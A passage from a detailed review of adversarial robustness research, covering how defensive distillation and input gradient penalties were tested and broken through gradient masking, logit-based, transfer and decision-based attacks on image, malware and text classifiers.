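Ross and Doshi-Velez computed adversarial examples on each of the four networks and tested all four on every set, so each network faced one white-box attack and three transfer attacks. This is the most useful feature of the design, because a network that only deprives attackers of a usable gradient will look robust in the white-box test but still fail on examples computed on the other networks.

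On MNIST and notMNIST, the FGSM examples computed on a distilled network were usually identical to the original images, because the gradient was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, so they fooled none of the networks. Against examples computed on another network, distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

The targeted attack worked on distilled networks even in the white-box setting. The reason follows from the formula for the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If the label is a wrong class $t$ and the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$, the gradient is approximately

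$$\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t.$$

High confidence makes the FGSM gradient vanish, but not the gradient of the loss for a chosen target class, which points directly towards closing the gap between the logits of the predicted and target classes. An attacker could therefore get around the defence by choosing a target class. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that distilled networks were about as vulnerable to this attack as the others, and that adversarial examples computed on distilled networks also fooled other networks.

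Their test used the same dataset and attack as Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 report, but a different network and temperature, so it isn't an exact replication. Even so, it suggests that the attack's low success rate in the report was probably due to the attack failing to run properly rather than to the network's robustness to altered images.

### How the penalised networks did

Networks trained with the gradient penalty, by contrast, kept high accuracy on all three datasets against FGSM examples computed on the other networks. Adversarially trained networks were sometimes slightly more accurate at budgets up to 0.3, the value used in their training, but the penalised networks generally did better at larger budgets. The penalised networks were similarly robust to transferred TGSM examples.

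The penalised networks were less robust to white-box attacks. In the 2017 paper, Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that the networks seemed vulnerable to these attacks. Ross's 2018 thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes the same experiments in more detail. As the budget grew, penalised networks lost accuracy more slowly than undefended ones but faster than adversarially trained ones. Ross concludes that the penalty gives a substantial gain against white-box attacks, though not quite as large as that from adversarial training. In the earlier paper, Ross and Doshi-Velez had claimed robustness equal to or better than that of adversarial training, but their results support this only for transferred examples.

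Even that comparison set the gradient penalty against a fairly weak form of adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had learned from single-step FGSM examples, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that such training can fail to give any robustness against PGD at larger perturbation budgets. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not train a network on multi-step attacks.

FGSM examples computed on the penalised networks fooled all the other networks about as well as they fooled the penalised ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this as evidence that the penalty doesn't work by gradient masking. Images made by following a masked gradient fool neither the masked network nor any other. The penalty makes the gradient smaller, so the attacker needs a larger change, but it also makes the gradient's direction more informative. Their interpretation is plausible, and the contrast with distillation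 on MNIST supports it, but a multi-step attack might still find much smaller changes than a single step does.

The same finding weakens the result on transferred examples. An attacker who can't see a penalised network can train another one with the same penalty and use it to compute adversarial examples. On SVHN, none of the networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested stayed accurate on adversarial examples computed on a penalised network.

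Ross and Doshi-Velez also trained an SVHN network with both the penalty and adversarial training. It was the most robust against white-box FGSM and against examples from ordinary networks, but examples from penalised networks defeated it too. The two methods appear to protect against somewhat different errors. When MNIST examples were generated from ordinary or adversarially trained networks at a budget of 0.4, those that fooled an adversarially trained network overlapped relatively little with those that fooled a penalised one. They therefore suggested that defenders might benefit from combining several differently trained networks.

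### Would the altered images fool a person?

Ross and Doshi-Velez judged accuracy to be a misleading measure for JSMA and for TGSM with several steps. Without a limit, JSMA keeps changing pixels until the network gives the target answer. Against the penalised networks, it often had to change a digit so much that it looked more like the target than the original. If an attack turns a 0 into a convincing 6, accuracy counts the answer "6" as an error even though it is reasonable.

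To test this, they ran a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 altered images, one for every combination of ten original digits and three networks: ordinary, distilled and penalised. The images were either MNIST digits altered with JSMA or SVHN digits altered with ten steps of TGSM, and every one had fooled the network it was made for. Participants didn't know the original label. They wrote down the most plausible and second most plausible digits, or noted that none was plausible.

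The table gives two percentages for each network. "Fooled" means the participant chose the attacker's target as the most plausible digit. "Reasonable" means the participant listed the target as plausible or found the image unrecognisable.

| Judgement | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fooled | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
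| SVHN, fooled | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN, reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

Participants found the penalised network's mistakes the most understandable on both datasets. When they later compared grids of MNIST examples, they all described clear differences between the penalised network and the other two. One participant called many of the penalised network's examples "actually fairly convincing". Several saw little difference between the ordinary network and the distilled one.

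The sample was small. Eleven people each judged 30 images, which gives 330 judgements, or about 55 for each network and dataset, so 16.4% is roughly nine judgements and 2.0% is one. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared how often the ordinary and penalised networks made *unreasonable* mistakes, and report p-values of 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. These p-values do not apply to the more striking difference between 16.4% and 2.0%.

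The networks in the study also differed from those in the accuracy tests. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained them for only four epochs, which made the ordinary network more robust than usual. They used a different penalty, on the gradient of the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and a uniform distribution, which doesn't depend on the correct label. In the accuracy tests, this penalty had done slightly worse against FGSM than the standard one.

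Another reason for caution is that people misread digits more often when more pixels have changed. In the paper's MNIST examples, JSMA could alter up to a quarter of the pixels, well above the 14.29% at which people's accuracy had dropped in the earlier experiment. Some of the penalised network's advantage may be due to the larger changes needed to fool it. That would still be evidence that the network is robust, but not that it makes decisions in a more human way.

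The study left out the adversarially trained network, but Ross and Doshi-Velez still suggested that adversarial training, like distillation, doesn't make adversarial examples more understandable. They noted that a larger study would have to confirm this. Later evidence contradicts them, at least for stronger forms of adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. When the changes came from an adversarially trained network and had an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers didn't match the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed on an undefended network had very little effect.

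Changes that fool both a network and a person don't prove that the two classify images in the same way. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used images generated to make pairs of adversarially trained networks confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On images generated to make a given network disagree with another, its answer matched a participant's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched a participant's at least 85% of the time. Nobody has run either experiment on networks trained with a gradient penalty.

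### What a failed attack proves

When an attack fails, the network has withstood that attack, with those settings and that budget. Adversarial examples may still lie nearby. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, expressed the difference as a quantity they call obscurity:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, f).$$

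Here $R(\theta)$ is the network's average loss at the worst possible change within the budget, and $\hat{R}(\theta, f)$ is its average loss at the changes that attack $f$ actually finds. No attack can do more damage than the worst change, so obscurity, the difference between the two losses, is never negative. A low measured loss can mean that the network is robust or that its obscurity is high, and repeating the same attack can't show which. If a different attack does more damage, obscurity to the first attack was at least as large as the difference between the two results. In effect, Ross and Doshi-Velez revealed obscurity in defensive distillation this way when they switched from FGSM to TGSM.

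Transfer attacks can mislead in the same way. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended network whose accuracy barely changed under a transfer attack but fell to 0% under the best white-box attack. Examples computed on one network fool another only if the two have similar weaknesses. The penalty's best results came from transfer attacks, so those results need the most careful interpretation. They show that a penalised network doesn't share all the weaknesses of ordinary, distilled and FGSM-trained networks, but it could still have many of its own.

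This reasoning later became standard advice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Papernot co-wrote, says that withstanding attacks not adapted to a defence is "necessary but not sufficient", and that such tests have very limited value by themselves. It recommends that anyone proposing a defence first ask why existing attacks fail on it, and then try to build one that succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack's popularity as partly a response to this advice.

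Even AutoAttack can fail against a defence that its designers didn't anticipate. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses defences that add dummy classes to the network's real ones. Standard attacks try to change the network's answer to any class other than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to reach. The attack then stops and records a success, although reaching a dummy class doesn't defeat the defence. The test therefore overstates the defence's robustness.

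Neither of the original evaluations met the 2019 standard. Papernot and colleagues ran one attack and attributed its failure to the smoothness they had hoped to produce. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried more attacks, and their use of transferred examples was an improvement, but they never measured the accuracy of their penalised networks under a strong multi-step attack, although PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack already existed. They ran TGSM with 10 or 15 steps, but only to produce images for people to look at.

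In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty and attacked them with the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps within the budget. After ten steps at a budget of 0.1, the penalised MNIST network was still 87.9% accurate, compared with 22.5% for an undefended network. The penalised network's accuracy fell to 19.9% at a budget of 0.2 and 0% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3/255, the penalised network was 19.1% accurate under one-step FGSM and 2.6% under the ten-step attack, compared with 6.2% and 0.1% for the undefended network.

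These results confirm that single-step tests had made the penalty look better than it was, although on MNIST it still gave real protection at the smallest budget. The CIFAR-10 figures probably understate how well the method can work. Yu and colleagues used small networks and were promoting a rival penalty, based on logits, which scored 50.1% in the same ten-step test. Finlay and Oberman's penalised CIFAR-10 network later did far better at 8/255, a budget more than twice as large.

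## Attacks designed to defeat defensive distillation

By mid-2016, two published attacks had mostly failed against distilled networks, and nobody had established why. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner traced the failures to the size of the logits. This let them make JSMA work again with a few small changes.

### Why the gradients vanish

Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns logits roughly 100 times larger. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

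Take a ten-class network that gives the correct class a logit of 1,000 and every other class a logit of 0. During training, the division turns these into 10 and 0. The correct class gets a probability of 0.9996 and each wrong class gets about 0.00005, which are unremarkable values for a well-trained network. At a temperature of 1, each wrong class gets

$$\frac{1}{e^{1000}+9} \approx 10^{-434}.$$

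The probabilities of the wrong classes are smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores them as zero and stores the probability of the correct class, $p_y$, as exactly 1. Every term in the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is multiplied by either $p_y - 1$ or the probability of a wrong class, so the gradient is zero however strongly the logits depend on the image.

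A gap of 1,000 is larger than on a typical image, because the gap between two logits can't exceed their L1 norm. But much smaller gaps also cause problems. In this example, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 20, which removes one term of the gradient. The other probabilities round to zero at a gap of about 104. Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the softmax restores a usable gradient without changing any classification.

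This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to attackers but adversarial examples still exist close to its inputs. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot co-wrote. Masking also explains the tiny derivatives that Papernot and colleagues measured in 2015 and took as a sign of smoothness.

In their longer study of August 2016, Carlini and Wagner found that zero gradients also stopped DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Zero gradients stopped the L-BFGS attack too, the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used when they first described adversarial examples. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on logits.

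JSMA has two versions. The original used the derivatives of the logits, but its inventors told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the softmax probabilities when attacking distilled networks. The softmax version fails because its derivatives vanish. The logit version has usable derivatives but gives every logit the same importance. It may skip a pixel change that would raise the target's logit from 10 to 20 because the change would also raise the combined logits of the other classes from −100 to −80. Skipping it can be a mistake, because a class whose logit rises from −40 to −20 still has a probability near zero. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.

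### Repairing JSMA

In July, Carlini and Wagner made three changes to the attack. They took derivatives of the softmax output instead of the logits, and they divided the logits by the training temperature first:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big).$$

They also simplified the choice of pixel. Instead of searching for the best pair, the new version looks at one pixel at a time and picks the one that maximises

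$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{F}_j}{\partial x_p},$$

where $t$ is the target class and $x_p$ is the value of pixel $p$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero and the second term disappears. The attack simply picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

The repaired JSMA attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, less than 5% of the image. The 2015 version of JSMA succeeded less than 1% of the time at that temperature. Carlini and Wagner report that the repaired attack also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100.

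The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels on average. This is good evidence that the distilled network was no harder to attack, at least on MNIST and when the attacker changes only a few pixels. The figures also suggest that it was easier to attack, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work well on distilled networks.

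To make the repair, an attacker has to know that the logits are too large and by roughly what factor. Papernot and colleagues had doubted that such knowledge of the defence could help an attacker. They had also expected the higher confidence of distilled networks to make them strictly better models, but this confidence hid the gradients.

### Attacks on the logits

In the August study, Carlini and Wagner built new attacks rather than repairing an old one. These attacks use the objective $f$, which compares the target class's logit with the highest of the other logits, without applying the softmax.

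"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" gives a reason to avoid the softmax even when attacking undefended networks. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The gradient of a cross-entropy objective averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. No single value of the constant $c$, which balances the size of the change against the misclassification, works well at both points. Larger logits make the flat part of the curve even flatter, but an objective based on the logits avoids this problem.

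The L2 attack minimises the objective directly. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ with respect to that pixel to estimate how much the change helped, then excludes the least useful pixel from further changes. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more.

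For the L-infinity norm, Carlini and Wagner penalise every pixel change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because the optimiser shrinks one pixel's change while another grows to replace it.

All three attacks succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change to an image when the attacker picks a wrong class at random. The L0 figures are the number of pixels changed, and the others are based on pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

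| Norm and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, writing that their L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse against distillation and their L-infinity attack did about equally well. This fits the MNIST results but understates the increase on CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances grew by around 80%. Part of that increase could come from chance differences between trained networks, or from soft labels reducing overfitting. The ordinary network overfitted severely, classifying 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of new ones. The study provides no direct evidence for either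 explanation.

Even if the increase is real, it gives little protection. An L-infinity change of 0.023 is about 6 brightness steps out of 255, within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8. The L0 figures, which count changed pixels, allow the most direct comparison with the 2015 results. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that distillation made attackers change about nine times as many pixels on MNIST, but a better attack needed to change only 19% more.

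Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. When they attacked these networks with their own implementation of JSMA, its success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the L2 attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. The original results were therefore reproducible, but they showed that JSMA became less effective at higher temperatures, rather than that the networks became more robust. Carlini and Wagner report this temperature test only for MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger distances on CIFAR-10.

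### Two puzzles with single-step attacks

Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM succeed against a distilled network, although it had repaired JSMA. FGSM fails against such a network because the gradient is almost always zero, so the division should have fixed the attack. They wrote that they couldn't explain why it didn't.

Their version of FGSM tried to make the network predict a chosen class, which is hard to do in a single step. On ordinary MNIST networks, it reached a randomly chosen class on only 42% of images and the most difficult class on none. A poor result against distilled networks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Papernot and McDaniel had reported that FGSM succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of images at a budget of 0.3. Against the distilled MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack needed an average change of only 0.18 for a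 random target and 0.25 for the most difficult one. So for a typical image, adversarial examples existed within the budget, but FGSM didn't find them.

Studies also disagree about how well targeted FGSM works against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that it had no gradient to follow, but Ross and Doshi-Velez later found that the same kind of attack worked well. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) supports Ross and Doshi-Velez, arguing that defensive distillation in principle can't stop targeted attacks, including ones simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's.

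The difference may come down to how the software computes the loss. For a target class $t$, the loss is $-\log p_t$. With a logit gap of 1,000, a program that computes $p_t$ before taking the logarithm gets zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A program that combines the two steps computes

$$-\log p_t = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_t,$$

which it can evaluate accurately as 1,000 and differentiate without trouble. Two researchers could then run the same attack on the same network and reach opposite conclusions about the defence. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

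### Attacks that avoid the defended network's gradients

An attacker can also fool a distilled network without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and used them against a distilled one. To make the examples more likely to transfer, they raised $\kappa$, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed the others on the ordinary network.

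Carlini and Wagner first tried this with two ordinary networks, each trained on half the data. The success rate rose roughly linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Transfer to a network distilled at T = 100 also reached 100%, but only at $\kappa = 40$. This higher margin fits the modest increases in the table above. A larger margin generally requires a larger change to the image, and they don't report the sizes of these changes, so we can't tell from this experiment how small a transferable change can be.

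*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes a transfer attack that doesn't need the defender's training data. The attacker sends images to the defended network, collects the labels it returns, and trains a substitute network on them. Distillation prevented a direct attack on the defended network, but adversarial examples computed on the substitute still fooled it. In *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and others concluded more generally that a defence remains open to transfer attacks if it hinders the search for adversarial examples without correcting the network's mistakes.

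*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradient from any network. The attack starts with an image that the network misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original image, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. In the paper's experiments, FGSM failed on distilled networks but the Boundary Attack succeeded, and the distilled networks were not significantly more robust than ordinary ones.

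Attacks using repaired gradients, logits, substitute networks or final decisions all defeat defensive distillation, so its failure is very unlikely to be peculiar to one attack.

### The extended version of 2017

Papernot and McDaniel responded with an extended version of defensive distillation, which changes the part that had failed. It keeps the temperature at 1, so the network doesn't have to compensate for division by a higher temperature. It also adds an "outlier" class, which lets the network reject an image. This class's share of each label depends on the uncertainty measured with dropout. The extended version is known to make about 70% more errors on unmodified MNIST images.

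The benefit is harder to judge. First, dropout measures the first network's uncertainty about the training images, not about images an attacker has altered. The second network has to generalise from ambiguous training images to altered ones, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will. Second, Carlini and Wagner's objective requires the target's logit to exceed every other logit, which on the extended network includes the outlier class's. A successful attack therefore produces an image that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen digit without flagging it. Counting how often standard attacks end in the outlier class wouldn't test the defence against this attack. Measuring how much the attack has to change an image would be more informative.

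### Malware

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tested the original method outside image classification, on networks that detect malicious Android apps. They used the DREBIN dataset, which contains 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It describes each app with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera.

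An attacker here can't make tiny changes, because a feature is either present or absent. Removing a feature might break the app, so Grosse and colleagues adapted JSMA to only add features, up to 20 per app. They allowed only features that a developer can add with a line in the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions.

Without a defence, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 40% malware, misclassified 64.01% of the malicious apps it had previously caught once they were altered. Distillation reduced the figure to 38.5%. It also caused considerably more unaltered malware to be missed and lowered overall accuracy to between 93% and 95%, from about 96% to 98%. Grosse and colleagues considered a misclassification rate of around 40% still rather high, and noted that the improvement was much smaller than on images.

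Even this improvement is doubtful. Grosse and colleagues' attack follows the derivatives of the softmax output, which vanish when logits grow. If no permitted feature has a positive derivative, the algorithm stops and records a failure. A saturated network could trigger that rule without being any more robust. The study dates from June 2016, a month before Carlini and Wagner's repair, and it didn't test dividing the logits or attacking through a substitute model. Its 38.5% success rate is best read as a lower limit on how often an attacker could succeed.

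### Text

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks to sort news articles into four categories and film reviews into good and bad. Their attack goes through the words of a text in order of their gradients. It deletes adverbs, and it replaces other words or inserts new ones beside them, using synonyms, common typing errors and words typical of one category. In one news item, replacing "team" with "eventing" changed the network's classification from entertainment to sport.

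They distilled networks at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40:

| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unmodified text | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Mean number of changes | 3.52 | 3.94–4.47 | 14.76 | 17.31–19.29 |
| Transferred examples that succeeded | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

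The attacker needed a few more changes on average, but the median stayed at two for news and rose only from three to four for reviews. Soll and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but for reviews it was between 6 and 10.5 percentage points, which is large for so little protection.

Soll and colleagues were surprised that distillation didn't even appear to work, although it had on images. Their procedure differed from the original in a way that probably matters. The original method trains the first network at a high temperature, which inflates its logits. Soll and colleagues instead trained it "as usual" and raised the temperature only to compute its soft labels. The second network, trained at the same temperature, comes closest to those labels by copying the first one's logits, which had not been inflated. The researchers also gave the hard labels a 10% share of the loss,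 which would enlarge the logits somewhat, but not by a factor of the temperature T. Their networks would then have had mostly usable gradients, which would explain why the attack worked from the start.

### Distilling a network that is already robust

The same reasoning fits an experiment in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* by Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019). They trained a ResNet18 "teacher" on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then distilled it at a temperature of 30 into two "students", another ResNet18 and a smaller network, MobileNetV2. All three networks had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under 20-step PGD, so distillation didn't give the students even superficial protection against this gradient-based attack.

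They then replaced the teacher with an adversarially trained ResNet18, whose robust accuracy was 44.46%. Its students were trained only on unmodified images and the teacher's soft labels, but still reached robust accuracies of 40.13% for ResNet18 and 38.21% for MobileNetV2. Distillation can evidently transfer robustness from teacher to student, but it doesn't create it.

A student doesn't reliably inherit its teacher's robustness. A larger adversarially trained teacher, a WideResNet with 45.75% robust accuracy, produced a MobileNetV2 student with only 5.46%. On CIFAR-100, a similar teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

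Goldblum and colleagues therefore brought attacked images back into training. Their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), works as follows:

1. Compute an adversarial example for each training image against the current student, using PGD.
2. Run the unmodified image through the teacher to get its soft label.
3. Train the student to give the adversarial example the same soft label.

The MobileNetV2 student reached 50.22%, more than its teacher, the adversarially trained ResNet18. Like defensive distillation, ARD uses soft labels and a temperature. But its robustness comes from adversarially training both the teacher and the student, so its results are not evidence that defensive distillation works.

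Most recent papers with similar names belong to this line of research. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tests its students with AutoAttack and finds that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses adversarially trained teachers to help train networks that can be proved robust within a budget.

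The phrase "distillation defence" now also has an unrelated meaning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) is about methods that stop competitors from copying a model by training on its outputs.

The original method still appears in lists of defences. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on systems that learn by trial and error, gives it its own section. Citing Carlini's work, the survey concludes that defenders must combine defensive distillation with other measures, such as adversarial training and attack detection. It adds that the method may leave networks open to attacks that don't use gradients. That understates the problem, because attacks that do use gradients also succeed when they work from the logits. A combination with adversarial training would also need to be compared with adversarial training alone to show whether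 distillation had contributed anything.

Xuan and colleagues' 2025 experiments with high-temperature training show that the old effect still misleads standard tests.

### Lessons for testing defences

After breaking defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner asked anyone proposing a defence to run two tests, both of which defensive distillation fails. The first is to run a strong attack on the defended network, preferably in the L2 norm. The second is to create high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and check that they don't transfer to the defended one.

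Many later defences had the same flaw in more elaborate forms. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially, under the conditions set in each defence's paper.

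They distinguish three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. It may make gradients missing or wrong, through an operation with no derivative or through numerical instability. It may add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run misleads the attacker about the next. Or it may involve such a long chain of computation that gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Their way around missing gradients resembles the division by T. The attacker runs the real network forward, but on the backward pass replaces the part that blocks gradients with a similar function that has a useful derivative.

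Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that gradients may be at fault:

- Single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

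Distilled networks show at least two of these. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests, FGSM examples generated on other networks fooled distilled networks more often than white-box FGSM did. When the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged at any budget, so its success rate can't rise as the budget grows. Papernot and McDaniel report FGSM results for only one budget, 0.3. Repeating the test at larger budgets would have taken little work and might have exposed the problem.

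The two remaining defences in the ICLR study were both forms of adversarial training and didn't obfuscate their gradients. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 0.031, which was consistent with the published claims.

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, though almost all had undergone such tests. Most were no more accurate under attack than an undefended baseline.

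One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so even small changes to the image make the network's output jump. More often, the original tests had less obvious flaws. Some researchers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Others had given the attack a loss that didn't correspond to success, so even maximising it perfectly might not have caused an error.

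Tramèr and colleagues found that adding another defence to adversarial training often made the network *less* robust, although several papers had claimed that their defence worked best in this combination. If the attack used during training can't find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them. Masked gradients can cause the attack to fail in this way and so undermine adversarial training that would otherwise have worked, which is another reason for caution about combining it with defensive distillation.

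Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the thirteen defences. They used simpler attacks than the papers that proposed the defences, usually plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

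## Stronger tests of input gradient regularisation

The attacks that defeated defensive distillation used the network's logits or did not use its gradients at all. Input gradient regularisation could fail in the same way, because a network can have small input gradients without being robust. Two studies have tested networks trained with this regularisation against both kinds of attack. In each study, the networks were much more robust than ordinarily trained ones on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but usually less robust than networks trained with multi-step adversarial training.

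### Four attacks on every image

Finlay and Oberman used their finite-difference penalty to train two convolutional networks with ReLU units, a ResNeXt-34 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset with four methods:

- PGD;
- the Carlini-Wagner attack;
- the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions;
- LogBarrier, which they had helped to develop and which doesn't depend on the gradient at the original image.

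For each image, the researchers kept the smallest successful change that any of the four methods found. PGD usually found it, but for a significant share of images another method found a smaller one. A network whose only defence was hiding its gradients might have stopped PGD, but it would probably have failed against the Boundary Attack.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each network got wrong, with budgets in the L-infinity norm:

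| Training | Unmodified images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% |
| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| Seven-step PGD at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% |
| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% |

With the stronger penalty, the network still classified about 41% of images correctly at 8/255, compared with about 1% for the undefended network. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached about 54%, 12.7 percentage points higher, but the penalised network made far fewer errors on unmodified images than the adversarially trained one.

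Finlay and Oberman write that adversarially trained networks were more robust than their best networks by only about 5%. At 8/255, this is true only of the network adversarially trained at 2/255, whose training did not include such large changes. That network also made fewer errors than the penalised one in all three columns, although the difference at 2/255 could be chance in a sample of 1,000. The penalised network's clear advantage was a shorter training time.

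After training with a strong L2 penalty, the nearest adversarial example to a CIFAR-10 image was at an average L2 distance of 0.81, compared with 0.74 after adversarial training at 8/255. However, the penalised network misclassified 20.31% of unmodified images, and the adversarially trained network was trained against L-infinity attacks. A fair comparison would need adversarial training with L2 attacks, which the study doesn't include.

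The ImageNet results were much weaker, even though an answer counted as wrong only if the correct class wasn't among the network's five most likely ones. The strongest penalty cut the error at 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%, but at 8/255 the error was still 95.93%, compared with 98.94% for the undefended network. The penalty used the L2 norm, although the L1 norm is the natural match for L-infinity attacks. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison, because training one would have taken too long.

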